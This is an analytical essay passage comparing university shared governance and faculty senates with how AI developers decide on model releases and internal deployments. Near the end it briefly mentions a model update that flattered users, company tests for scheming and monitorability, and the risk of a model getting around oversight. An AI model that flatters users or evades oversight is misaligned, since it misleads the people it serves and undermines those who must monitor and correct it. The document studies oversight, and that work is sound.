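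Cohen, March and Olsen turned this idea into a computer simulation. In the simulation, each decision requires energy from the participants, and it requires more as more problems are attached to it. The organisation decides once the people present supply enough energy. A decision can therefore stall because it has attracted too many problems, even if nobody opposes the original proposal.

In the simulation, people make decisions in three ways. In "resolution", they work through the attached problems, which is the textbook approach. In "oversight", they decide quickly, before any problems have become attached. In "flight", the problems move to another open decision, and people then make the original decision without solving them. Flight and oversight were common, and resolution was not the usual way.

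A quick decision may therefore be one that nobody examined closely. The model also suggests that the return probability r may not fall after each revision, because members at next month's meeting may have missed last month's debate and can reopen it. A simulation can show that this is possible, but not how many of a real senate's delays it causes. The model still offers a plausible warning for AI developers. If a staff body met only to discuss launches, employees unhappy about a military contract or their pay might well bring up those complaints there because they had nowhere else to raise them.

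### Attempts to build something faster

Universities have tried to avoid these problems with new structures. In 1983 George Keller recommended "joint big decision committees", small groups of administrators and professors that would set priorities for the whole campus. Later research found that many of these committees disbanded and others never got started. Most did not work as hoped. According to Kezar and Eckel, they were no more efficient, and people on campus felt less ownership of the decisions. Jack Schuster and colleagues studied similar strategic planning councils at ten institutions in 1994 and found them unsuccessful too.

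Kezar and Eckel conclude from such failures that structure has less effect than the people involved and their relationships. But they also find that a senate of 100 members tends to take longer than one of 30, and that committees work faster when they have a clearly defined job, members with relevant expertise, and enough secretarial support. These findings fit the garbage can model fairly well, since people have less reason to bring unrelated problems to a committee with a narrow task.

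Universities also avoid some delay by letting colleges and departments make some decisions on their own. Karl Weick, an organisational theorist, described universities as "loosely coupled", meaning that their parts can act without waiting for each other. In Kezar and Eckel's example, a college of education can adapt to a new teacher certification exam without making the physics department change its degree. If the change fails, the damage mostly stays within the college. AI developers can do the same with experiments that stay within one team, but this works less well for a model that every team will use, because a fault in it will spread beyond one team.

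### Do universities with stronger faculties perform worse?

McCormick and Meiners (1988), in *University Governance*, reported that the more control the faculty had, the worse the university performed, as we would expect if faculty participation mostly causes delay and bad compromises. They used a property-rights approach, which economists use to study who gains and who loses from a decision. For instance, a professor who votes for an unwise new programme personally bears very little of its cost.

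William Brown challenged this result in 2001. Earlier work had treated faculty participation the same way whether the decision concerned hiring or construction. Brown separated decisions by type and found that greater faculty participation could help or hurt performance, depending on the type. This supports the general idea behind the 1966 Statement, that a group's weight should depend on the matter being decided. It also means a single score for "faculty control" can mislead, because a harmful effect on one kind of decision may hide a helpful effect on another.

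Theory can also support faculty participation. *Modeling the University Decision Process* (Carroll, Dickson and Ruseski, 2011) presents mathematical models of a university with and without it. The model without faculty participation predicts that universities may spend too much on things other than academic quality, such as athletics and recreation. If academic quality also benefits people outside the university, society may be better off when professors have a say. The prediction matches Bok's complaint about grandiose athletic projects, but it follows from the model's assumptions and is not evidence about real universities.

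Correlations between faculty power and university performance are weak evidence about cause, because universities don't get strong or weak senates at random. Causation may run the other way, from research to faculty power. Masten, in *An Academic Question*, asks why universities would have kept shared governance for so long if better arrangements existed, and connects its rise to the spread of research. A university that wants professors to invest years in research has to convince them that it won't take advantage of them later, and giving them authority over appointments makes that promise more believable. Someone who compared universities by their publications could then conclude that strong senates improve research, even if they had no effect on it.

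Comparing different types of institution can make shared governance look better or worse than it is. Kezar and Eckel cite a 1979 study that found real shared governance at only a small number of research universities and liberal arts colleges, and rarely at community colleges or comprehensive institutions. These types of institution also differ in wealth, size and students. Researchers can adjust for measured differences, but not for unmeasured ones such as a long history of distrust between professors and presidents, which might weaken both the faculty senate and the university.

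The measurements are also unreliable. "Participation" can mean a few advisory seats on a committee at one university and a vote for every professor at another. Performance is no easier to measure, because universities' goals are vague.

Researchers could test this better at a university that has changed its rules. Kentucky's senate has published its average approval time for the years before the trustees acted. If the university published the same figure for the years afterwards, along with the number of new programmes that later failed, researchers could compare the change with what happened over the same period at similar universities that kept their senates. This would still be only one case, but it would measure both speed and quality, which people have mostly judged from anecdotes.

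In 2004, Kezar and Eckel found virtually no research on how senates and governing boards interact, or on the academic councils, committees and deans' groups where proposals spend much of their time. They argued that a 1998 RAND study, which concluded that universities respond too slowly, neither explained nor adequately supported its assumptions about how quickly universities should decide. They called for research on what response time would be acceptable. The presidents and reformers who have complained more recently do not specify one.

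### Closing a programme

Ending an academic programme is a hard test for shared governance because professors must agree to something that will hurt colleagues, and Kington thinks the system fails it. People feel strongly when a college has to decide the minimum number of students needed to keep a programme going, and in Kington's experience consulting everyone delays the decision.

In 2000, Peter Eckel published case studies of universities that were closing programmes. According to a review he later wrote with Kezar, his main finding was that an effective process depended largely on people agreeing on what to expect and on the university keeping to its accepted norms while deciding. This held even when the university was closing whole departments, so professors can take part in a decision that closes some of their own departments.

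The cases only partly rebut Kington's argument. We cannot tell from universities that went through with closures how many others gave up, or never tried because they expected a fight. But the cases do contradict the stronger claim that faculty participation makes such decisions impossible.

The Chronicle of Higher Education's advice article *What to Consider When Closing an Academic Program* tells administrators not to bypass the faculty's procedures. Professors may spot mistakes in the plan, and administrators who skip the process risk a second dispute over whether they had the right to decide at all. That dispute can take longer than the consultation would have.

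### When the delay is worth it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that delaying a new degree by a semester costs a university $300,000 in lost tuition, and that a failed degree costs it $3 million. The delay then pays for itself if the review prevents a failure in more than one out of every ten proposals. AGB's position makes sense if delay is expensive and reviews rarely catch anything, while Bok's makes sense if failures are expensive and reviews often catch them. Neither AGB nor Bok offers real figures.

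Delay and error may both do far more harm at an AI developer than at a university. The developer feels the losses from delay directly but may bear only part of the harm from a dangerous release, since much of it can fall on outsiders. Its managers will therefore tend to see delay as worse, relative to error, than it is for society as a whole.

The comparison also changes if it includes the time needed to carry out the decision. Some theorists cited by Kezar and Eckel argue that decisions made with many people take longer to reach but less time to implement, because the people involved understand them and feel ownership of them. Birnbaum makes a related argument from procedural justice, though the evidence is mixed on whether a fair process leads people to accept decisions that go against them.

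The pandemic tested this claim, since universities had to move teaching online suddenly. Bahls (2023), in *Transforming Shared Governance Into an Engine for Agility*, reports that some institutions bypassed shared governance and even suspended their faculty handbooks. Professors there refused to teach or to follow the new protocols, and some faculties held votes of no confidence. Other institutions appointed a task force of trustees, professors, administrators and students, and met frequently with faculty leaders. They also agreed in advance which indicators might lead them to close or reopen the campus, and tracked these on a shared dashboard.

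Bahls, who led Augustana College in Illinois for 19 years, advises colleges on shared governance and so has an interest in its reputation. The article doesn't count how many institutions fared well or badly under each approach. Bahls does not defend a faculty veto, which according to the article would mean the board had given up its legal duty to the institution. Still, the dashboard is a useful idea whatever happened elsewhere, because people did the slow work of agreeing on the conditions beforehand so that they could act quickly once the numbers changed.

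Scott Cowen, a former president of Tulane University, has a different solution for emergencies. *Shared Governance Does Not Mean Shared Decision Making* (Cowen, 2018) describes governance as having two speeds, slow for everyday business and "pedal-to-the-metal for existential decisions", with authority resting with the president and the board. Many organisations behave this way in a crisis, but it gives the faculty the least influence over the decisions that could do the most damage. It also gives a president a reason to describe an ordinary decision as existential. Indicators agreed in advance make that harder, because the president can't declare an emergency just by asserting one.

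Approval times leave out the delay before anyone proposes a reform, which Bok's essay for AGB suggests can be much longer. American colleges' graduation rates had stagnated for many years, and the time students spent studying had fallen by 40 percent since the early 1960s. Yet presidents ranked academic matters low among their concerns, and busy professors were reluctant to take on reforms that would need long discussion. Only 16.5 percent of chief academic officers thought academic rigour had declined on their own campus, while 72 percent agreed that quality and rigour were real problems elsewhere. Bok blames academic leaders and their faculties most, and boards to a lesser extent. Even daily senate meetings would not have shortened this delay, because for most of those decades the senate had no proposal to consider.

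## How does faculty governance lose its power to administrators and legislatures?

A faculty senate can keep its meetings and formal powers while administrators make the important decisions elsewhere. For *Understanding Faculty Senates*, a study of what American senates do in practice, Minor visited 12 campuses, interviewed 51 people there, and telephoned 42 senate presidents at doctoral universities. Minor first sorted senates into six types based on common themes in the interviews, then reduced these to four, which Pigg's *Locating Power at the Heart of Conflict* (2004) lists as functional, influential, ceremonial and subverted.

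A functional senate looks after the curriculum, tenure and working conditions, but it mostly reacts to what the administration does. An influential senate also affects budgets, athletics and the choice of senior administrators. A ceremonial senate barely operates. A subverted senate still meets, but others make the real decisions, such as a "kitchen cabinet" of people with access to the president. Professors may belong to that cabinet and so help subvert their own senate.

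A senate's size, committees and meeting schedule mostly didn't explain its influence, though Minor had expected them to. One professor said governance at a liberal arts college had failed for decades, then started working under a new president and provost with no change in structure. Presumably a change of president can also ruin a senate that works. The study can't show how common each type of senate is, and many interviewees led the senates they were judging.

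### Which decisions professors still control

For its 2021 survey, the AAUP asked one faculty leader at each of 585 four-year institutions who made decisions in 29 areas before the pandemic, and 396 replied. They answered on a five-point scale from "administrative dominance", where administrators decide essentially alone, to "faculty dominance".

Faculty normally prevailed on departmental curricula at 76 percent of institutions, on institution-wide curricula at 60 percent, and on creating new programmes at only 31 percent. Administrators decided essentially alone on budgets at 63 percent and on buildings at 72 percent. At 45 percent they also decided alone how many professors each department could have, so a department may control its curriculum but not the number of professors available to teach it.

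The AAUP also compared these results with surveys from 1971 and 2001. Faculty had gained authority over local matters such as tenure and the choice of department heads, but over the last two decades they had generally lost authority over institution-wide decisions. The comparison is rough because the AAUP changed its scale and only 12 areas appeared in all three surveys.

In *The Fall of the Faculty* (2011), the political scientist Benjamin Ginsberg blames the faculty's loss of power on the growth of administration. He argues that professors once ran much of the university part-time and then went back to teaching, whereas career administrators now run it and have an interest in expanding their own ranks. American colleges had one administrator for every 84 students in 1975 and one for every 68 in 2005. Over the same period, other professional staff grew from one for every 50 students to one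 for every 21, while the ratio of students to professors hardly changed.

By these figures, the number of administrators per student rose by about a quarter, while the number of other professionals more than doubled. Many of the new employees were therefore staff such as IT specialists and admissions officers, who don't normally overrule a faculty senate. Universities hired some of them to comply with regulations or to provide services that students wanted. Head counts also don't measure power, and the AAUP's surveys found that faculty authority over tenure grew even as administrations did.

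The historian Larry Gerber, whom the AAUP cites, gives a more convincing account of how growth gave administrators power. Universities created new offices, for matters such as risk management, where the faculty had no role. They also moved from a mostly tenured faculty to a mostly untenured one. Administrators could therefore gain power without taking any existing decision away from a faculty senate.

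### Crisis as an opportunity

During the pandemic, some university presidents and boards used the crisis to make lasting changes with little or no consultation, according to the AAUP's *COVID-19 and Academic Governance* (2021). AAUP members with no previous involvement investigated eight institutions for the report. The AAUP chose them because of serious complaints, so they do not represent American universities in general. The investigators objected to the lasting changes but accepted that some decisions, such as moving classes online, had to be quick.

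The dispute at Canisius College in Buffalo was partly about how much information faculty leaders received. In June 2020 the college faced a $20 million deficit, and its administration formed a budget group that included the senate's leaders and met four times over the summer. Members had to keep the discussions confidential, although the senate chair could report on them in general terms. According to faculty sources, the administration removed a dean from the group for sending colleagues a frank email about the first meeting. The college's lawyers maintained that members had received a complete account of the budget and could propose alternatives. One faculty member replied that the group had never discussed staffing or pay in any detail.

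In July, Canisius ended nine programmes and sent termination letters to 22 full-time professors. A committee with a majority of elected professors refused to review the dismissals because it lacked budget documents that the faculty handbook required. The dismissals went ahead anyway, and none of the 22 appealed, because the handbook allowed appeals only after the committee had made a recommendation. The AAUP investigators acknowledged that a proper process might have led to similar cuts. Still, the committee would have had much more power if the dismissals could not proceed without the documents. A staff body at an AI developer would need such a rule, or managers could withhold a test report and launch anyway.

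Administrations can also bypass a senate by creating a parallel committee. The AAUP found that temporary groups had encroached on or bypassed existing faculty bodies at most of the eight institutions. Ithaca College, which was not one of the eight, announced in October 2020 that it would cut 130 of about 550 faculty positions. By the end of February 2021, its president and provost had accepted every recommendation of a temporary "implementation committee", including cuts of 116 full-time-equivalent positions. The committee may have influenced which positions were cut, but the administration had already announced roughly how many.

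Professors who join such a group may lend credibility to a process they think is flawed, but if they refuse, the administration goes ahead without them. The AAUP recommends serving only if the faculty elects the members and they can report back freely, though a president in a hurry may not accept those terms.

Administrators sometimes take an academic decision away from the faculty by presenting it as financial. In December 2020 a dean at the University of Vermont proposed ending 12 majors, 11 minors and four graduate programmes. The curriculum is normally the faculty's responsibility, but the dean presented the closures as a response to a "long-term structural deficit". The dean admitted not consulting the faculty and could not see how to do so when proposing closures. The deficit may well have been real, but almost every academic decision costs money, so the same reasoning could justify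 excluding the faculty from nearly all of them.

The label can also work in the faculty's favour. At one university Minor studied, a senate that normally stayed out of budgets became assertive about a new dormitory because the building would change teaching and learning as well as the accounts. At an AI developer, managers might call a launch a "preview" or an "experiment" to keep it from a staff body that votes only on releases. The body's rules should therefore depend on what people will be able to do with the model, whatever the company calls the launch.

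Emergency powers are especially hard to reverse because administrators can use them to rewrite rules as well as suspend them, and rewritten rules stay in force after the emergency until someone changes them. In 2020 Kenneth Macur, the president of Medaille College, also in Buffalo, used an "act of God" clause in the faculty handbook to suspend the handbook, with the board's approval. He then laid off several professors, revoked tenure and rewrote the rules, telling the faculty that this was a chance "to do more than just tinker around the edges".

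Colleges already had a procedure for such a crisis. A college in severe financial trouble can formally declare "financial exigency", which allows it to dismiss tenured professors, and under AAUP standards the faculty takes part at every stage. None of the eight institutions declared it. The board of John Carroll University in Ohio tried to create an easier category, "budgetary hardship", which it could invoke if it projected a 6 percent cumulative loss of net revenue over three years. The administration could then dismiss tenured professors without appeal. The regents of Kansas's public universities did set an end date for their emergency dismissal policy, but it was almost two years away.

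The AAUP concluded that the rules at the eight institutions were generally adequate, and that boards and administrations had ignored, changed or bypassed them. Better drafting alone would not have prevented this. A union contract can make such rules enforceable, but it may not stop an administration from overriding faculty. At the University of Akron, an arbitrator upheld the administration's use of an emergency clause in the union's agreement.

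### Agenda, membership and fatigue

A body can't warn anyone about a problem if it can't choose what to discuss. In February 2025 the University of Utah's president, Taylor Randall, halted a senate discussion of a resolution, backed by 23 senators, that accused a senior administrator of misconduct in tenure decisions. Randall cited a new state law, according to The Daily Utah Chronicle (2025), and argued that the administrator should have been able to see and discuss the claims before a public meeting. That concern was fair, but a right of reply at the next meeting would have met it. A later memo from Randall about senate discussions worried other professors, including Thi Nguyen, who told colleagues that the new policy made it "extremely easy" for an administration to prevent such debates (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025).

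Control over membership can be even more effective. In 2007, during a dispute over who could vote for the faculty senate at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, a private university in New York State, the provost suspended the senate on the grounds that it had not amended its constitution as the trustees had directed. According to an article abstract in Brandeis University's *Summary of Key Points & Reading List*, the faculty then voted overwhelmingly to restore the senate, but the trustees, president and provost ignored the vote. The senate had only ever advised the administration, which could have rejected its advice, so the suspension suggests that even an advisory body can be inconvenient if it speaks independently.

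Some senates weaken because professors stop taking part. Minor found that senates often had trouble getting anyone to lead them, and that in many cases the president was "the person left holding the shortest straw". The work takes time, and universities tend not to reward it. Senate presidents also change often, so they may have to negotiate with administrators who know the rules and the budget far better.

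Professors probably participate less in governance when they are ignored. Bruening, McCaulley and colleagues (2024), in *Report on Shared Governance in the University of Missouri System*, surveyed about 460 professors, and 81 percent were dissatisfied with shared governance at their own university. By far the most common complaint was that administrators made top-down decisions without seeking faculty input or after ignoring it. But some respondents blamed colleagues who had no interest in participating. Both groups may be right, since people have little reason to attend meetings that change nothing, and poor attendance gives administrators a reason to make decisions without faculty. Dissatisfied professors may have been more likely to answer the survey, and it took place in spring 2022, when the pandemic was still affecting morale.

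### Laws that limit senates

Since 2024, legislators in several American states have written limits on faculty senates into law.

| State and year | Main change at public universities |
|---|---|
| Utah, 2024 | Presidents may seek faculty input at their "sole discretion", and the faculty's own jurisdiction is limited to academic requirements, curriculum and instruction |
| Indiana, 2025 | Faculty governance bodies are advisory only |
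| Ohio, 2025 | A senate's feedback and recommendations are advisory |
| Texas, 2025 | Senates are advisory, only a governing board can create one, and the president names its officers |
| Alabama, 2026 | Much the same as in Texas, with exemptions for the two flagship universities |

Under Utah's law, a university senate may still decide other matters if lawmakers, the state's higher education board, the trustees or the president explicitly authorise it, according to the University of Utah. Its wider role therefore depends on permission from the people it might criticise. Indiana's legislators also gave the governor sole power to appoint Indiana University's trustees, the AAUP notes.

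The federal government has also put pressure on a faculty senate. In July 2025 the Department of Justice began investigating George Mason University's senate, which had passed a resolution defending the university's president and diversity programmes. The department demanded drafts of the resolution and the drafters' communications with each other. Members who expect such demands may become reluctant to put criticism in writing.

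Texas went furthest of the four states that acted in 2024 and 2025. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 37* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025, forbids boards to give a faculty senate the final decision on anything. It also bars anyone from using shared governance to "obstruct, delay, or undermine necessary institutional reforms", so a senate could hardly have a delaying veto.

The rules on membership may matter more than the senate's advisory status. Unless the board decides otherwise, a senate can have at most 60 members, with at least two from each college or school, one of whom the president appoints. If every college or school sends two, the president chooses half of the senate. In a senate of 60, the 30 appointees could defeat any motion that needs a majority, and would need only one elected member's vote to pass their own. The president also appoints the presiding officer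 and prescribes how the senate conducts its meetings.

Appointees can serve six years in a row, but elected members must take a two-year break after two years, so the elected half will always be short of experience. The university's administration can remove any member for missing meetings or for failing to carry out their responsibilities within the senate's "parameters", a term open to broad interpretation.

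Some of these changes only formalised powers that presidents already had. In November 1995, after two years of debate, Texas A&M's senate voted to require undergraduates to take two courses on American cultures and international subjects. Pigg recounts that the president, Ray Bowen, rejected the plan and told the senate that the university had never delegated control of the curriculum to it. The professors had assumed they had this authority, as faculty did on many other campuses.

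### What has happened since

Texas universities had little more than two months to comply with the law. Many of their boards meet only quarterly, so the August meeting was their last chance to act, according to *University, Community College Systems Decide the Fate of Faculty Senates* by Texas AFT, a teachers' union that opposed the law. On 21 August 2025, the boards of the University of Texas and University of Houston systems voted to replace their faculty senates with advisory bodies.

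Around the time the law took effect, a secretly recorded video of a Texas A&M class on gender identity led to much closer scrutiny of teaching. University systems reviewed thousands of courses, and some began to require advance approval for certain lessons on race, gender and sexuality (Priest, 2026, *Increased scrutiny of Texas colleges detailed in hearing*). By September 2026 the Texas A&M System was considering removing more than 200 courses from the core curriculum at 11 universities (Priest, 2026, *About 200 courses may be cut from Texas A&M System's core offerings*). Political pressure might have produced these reviews even if the old senates had survived, but the bodies through which professors could contest them were now weaker.

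In July 2026, professors and students told a news conference that Texas's SB 37 had led to self-censorship and that some people had left their universities. The same day, a state senate committee heard only from invited university administrators, who reported few problems. The committee's Republican members praised the law and said they wanted to strengthen it. Its chair, Paul Bettencourt, cited record enrolment as evidence that the law had not been disastrous. Enrolment doesn't measure self-censorship, since students may enrol without knowing anything about a faculty senate, and the critics' testimony doesn't establish how many professors censor themselves. The law's author, Brandon Creighton, is now chancellor of the Texas Tech system and wants to go further in restricting what professors may teach, according to Priest (2026), in *How Texas Tech's Brandon Creighton reshaped higher education*.

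Alabama followed with *HB580* (2026), in force since 1 October. It abolishes existing faculty senates unless the governing board has approved them under the new rules. By default, the president appoints a senate's leaders and half of its members. The law also bars a senate from making public statements for the institution, but specifically protects "confidential advisory recommendations".

Auburn University was exempt from the law, but its trustees acted before it took effect. On 5 June 2026 they voted unanimously to replace the faculty senate with a Presidential Academic Advisory Council, according to The Auburn Plainsman's *AU BOT dissolves faculty governance, approves Presidential Academic Advisory Council* (2026). Alabama Political Reporter's *Auburn board takes control of curricula, dissolves faculty senate* (2026) notes that they voted without discussion and that the senate had been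 only advisory. Auburn describes the new council as the primary forum for consulting faculty on academic matters. The UA System, which runs the University of Alabama, made a smaller change. It adopted a rule that its senates are advisory, which it described as longstanding practice.

### The case for the new laws

Supporters of these laws make a serious argument from democracy. Taxpayers help fund public universities, and in Texas an elected governor appoints the regents who govern them. Voters cannot remove a professor who blocks a reform. Troy Stubbs, who sponsored Alabama's law, said it was meant to ensure that each university's governing board has the power to make decisions (Holmes, 2026). A board also has a legal duty to the institution that it can't pass to a faculty senate, and even the 1966 Statement left final authority with the board.

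Obstruction is a reasonable worry too, and AGB complained about small factions long before the Texas law. Legislators who believe a university needs reform naturally don't want its employees to be able to wait them out.

These arguments support giving the board the final decision, and perhaps setting a deadline for the senate's advice. They are much weaker grounds for letting a president choose the senate's officers and half its members. A board can overrule an independent senate if the law gives it that power. But if the president controls both the senate and the administration, the board loses a source of information about the president. Regents who meet four times a year especially need such a source. So do an AI developer's directors, who may otherwise hear about a model's risks only from the executives who want to launch it.

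### Warning signs for any staff body

Some of the signs below can have innocent explanations. An uncontested election, for instance, may just mean that people are satisfied. But several signs together should worry members of a staff body, whether at a university, a hospital or an AI developer.

- Managers, or a chair they appointed, can take an item off the agenda.
- Members get the key documents after the decision, or may not discuss them with the people who elected them.
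- Management appoints members or can remove them.
- A new committee takes over a subject, and staff did not elect anyone on it.
- An emergency rule has no end date, or the people it empowers decide when the emergency is over.
- Managers rename a decision shortly before the body would have voted on it.
- Nobody wants to stand for election, and members get no working time for the job.
- Nobody can name a decision that the body delayed or changed in the past year.

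## Who decides on an AI release today, and how long do they have?

At the leading AI developers, executives make the final decision on a release and staff advise them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on catastrophic risks, gives that decision to the chief executive or their designee. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations, but leadership can decide without the group's participation so that it cannot "filibuster".

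### How a model gets through OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that may be unusually good at hacking. Before deployment, staff run automated tests and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and may judge whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. It may also ask for a deeper investigation, for example by outside experts.

If the model has crossed the "High" threshold, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report, which describes how the model might cause severe harm, what protections the company plans and how well they work. The group can then recommend deployment, more tests or stronger protections. Leadership can accept or reject these recommendations. If a model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold, the 2025 text also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical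 standard.

The group depends on the staff who run the tests, and their status is disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

OpenAI's leadership appoints every member of the group, all of them company leaders, for one-year terms. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. By comparison, the new Texas law lets a university president choose up to half of a faculty senate. The group's members may still give frank advice, and OpenAI promises to document their decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information.

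Employees can also report suspected violations of the policy. But a chief executive who launches a model against the group's advice has not violated it, because the policy gives the chief executive that decision. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it does not require leadership to answer the group's objections before a launch.

The board has more power. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee, which is made up of directors, could delay a launch over safety concerns, and that Altman no longer sat on it. The policy gives the advisory group no explicit right to appeal to the directors when leadership rejects its advice.

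Many launches never come under these rules. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The rules cover small updates only if the model's capabilities increase unexpectedly. OpenAI published this text in April 2025, the same month as the GPT-4o update that flattered users, which the rules probably would not have covered. A Safety Advisory Group veto would not have helped the testers who thought something was off, because the group had no obvious reason to review the launch.

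OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Even with these limits, a safeguard that staff relied on last month may no longer be required because of another company's release.

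### OpenAI's rules are changing

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), which noted that most of the document dated from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

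At the end of September, OpenAI was working on another framework, described in its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that would require structured safety documentation before a major training run could continue. This would be a useful addition because a model may already be dangerous by the time anyone proposes to release it.

OpenAI's published rules on who decides on a release still appear to be those from April 2025. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, refers readers to those rules for details of deployment governance.

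OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and the board's committee oversees them.

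Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident. If people disagree about publishing it, the group has the final say, whereas it only advises on whether to launch a model.

California's SB 53 gives these documents some legal force, since a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law could help staff if a company had promised them a binding role in its framework. At OpenAI, it would presumably protect the existing procedure, which allows leadership to overrule staff.

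### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

In the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic gave the release decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member charged with making the policy work. Employees wrote reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, and the two decision-makers sought feedback from inside and outside the company. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but they did not need permission. Anthropic revises the policy often, so these roles may have changed since.

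If the chief executive really could not proceed without the officer's agreement, the two came close to deciding jointly, which would give the officer more power than any member of OpenAI's advisory group has. However, the officer from late 2024 was Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic founder with far more standing than an ordinary safety researcher. The arrangement also relied on one person's judgement, with no vote or deliberation among staff.

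The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a majority of the company's board. They are not allowed to hold the company's stock directly, according to Fortune's article on its filing to go public (*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, October 2026). A delay that lowers the share price therefore costs them nothing directly, but it could cost many employees a lot.

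The seven founders hold a single share, through a jointly owned company, that carries 50.1 percent of the shareholder vote on almost everything except the trust's seats. This control ends if fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

It would be very hard for public shareholders to force a faster release on this company, and just as hard for staff to stop one, since neither arrangement gives them a vote as employees. The trustees can influence a launch by choosing directors who will supervise the chief executive closely. They would have to do this well before a dispute, because replacing a director could easily take longer than the few days in which executives decide on a launch.

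### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

The other three companies also leave the decision to senior people, though they describe those people in less detail. The table includes the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*. The companies may have revised them since.

| Company | Who prepares the case or advises | Who decides |
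|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testing staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Anthropic | Staff who write the capability and safeguard reports | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable | A corporate governance body, such as an internal safety council |
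| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and recommend how to deploy it | The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
| Meta | Research and product teams who assess the risks | A leadership team |

None of the five gives a body elected by staff any part in the decision. Google DeepMind comes closest to collective decision-making, because a council may have to find the safety case adequate before a general release. Council members can debate the case, but the company chooses them.

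Technical staff have some informal power in all five companies because executives need their reports. Someone who refuses to sign a report they think is wrong may delay a launch while managers find someone else to sign it. The frameworks don't recognise such a refusal or protect the person who makes it.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They drew up 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers scored each company on every criterion and supported the 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

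Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it matched the best practice found at any of the 12 companies on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
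| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can borrow governance arrangements from older industries, while some methods for analysing AI risks are still being developed. If they are right, companies can give someone independent the power to object without waiting for better science. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent for describing a similar post in detail, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25 percent each. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

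The frameworks' wording also left executives free to decide. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. It was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. OpenAI is fairly clear on this, but that doesn't give its staff any more power.

These scores measure written promises, so a company with a thin document but careful habits would do badly. Scoring also involves judgement, and the researchers all worked at SaferAI, which had already proposed the risk management framework behind the criteria. Siméon Campos led that proposal and co-wrote the study. The researchers acknowledge that aviation is a demanding standard for such a young industry. Their governance criteria cover matters such as advice and challenge, audit and board oversight, so a company could improve its score with a strong risk officer and still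 give the rest of its staff no binding voice.

### What companies don't disclose about internal use

Developers have no standard procedure for reporting on the models they use internally, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires them to describe how they have used a model and expect to use it. Neither specifies what they must disclose or make public.

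Outsiders often lack basic facts about power inside AI companies, such as how many employees have access to an unreleased model, which uses the company prohibits, or how many changes to its training process a human expert reviews. Publishing some of this could reveal research plans to competitors or help attackers avoid safeguards, so the paper suggests publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. The same information could help staff who want to object to an internal deployment, because one team may not know what another lets its agents do.

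OpenAI's legal framework covers models deployed externally. It covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", in connection with risks from a model getting around oversight. The company has become more open about internal deployment in other documents. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, has a section on the subject.

Internal use can also begin before outsiders have finished testing. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company reported that its external safety tests finished after broad internal deployment. Another had completed only some external tests before deploying internally, including those for scheming and cyberattacks. The answers are from July 2025, and companies have since tightened some of their rules.

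OpenAI now requires tests of a model's alignment, and of how easily people can monitor it, before employees use it outside an isolated research environment. Outside that environment, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞.

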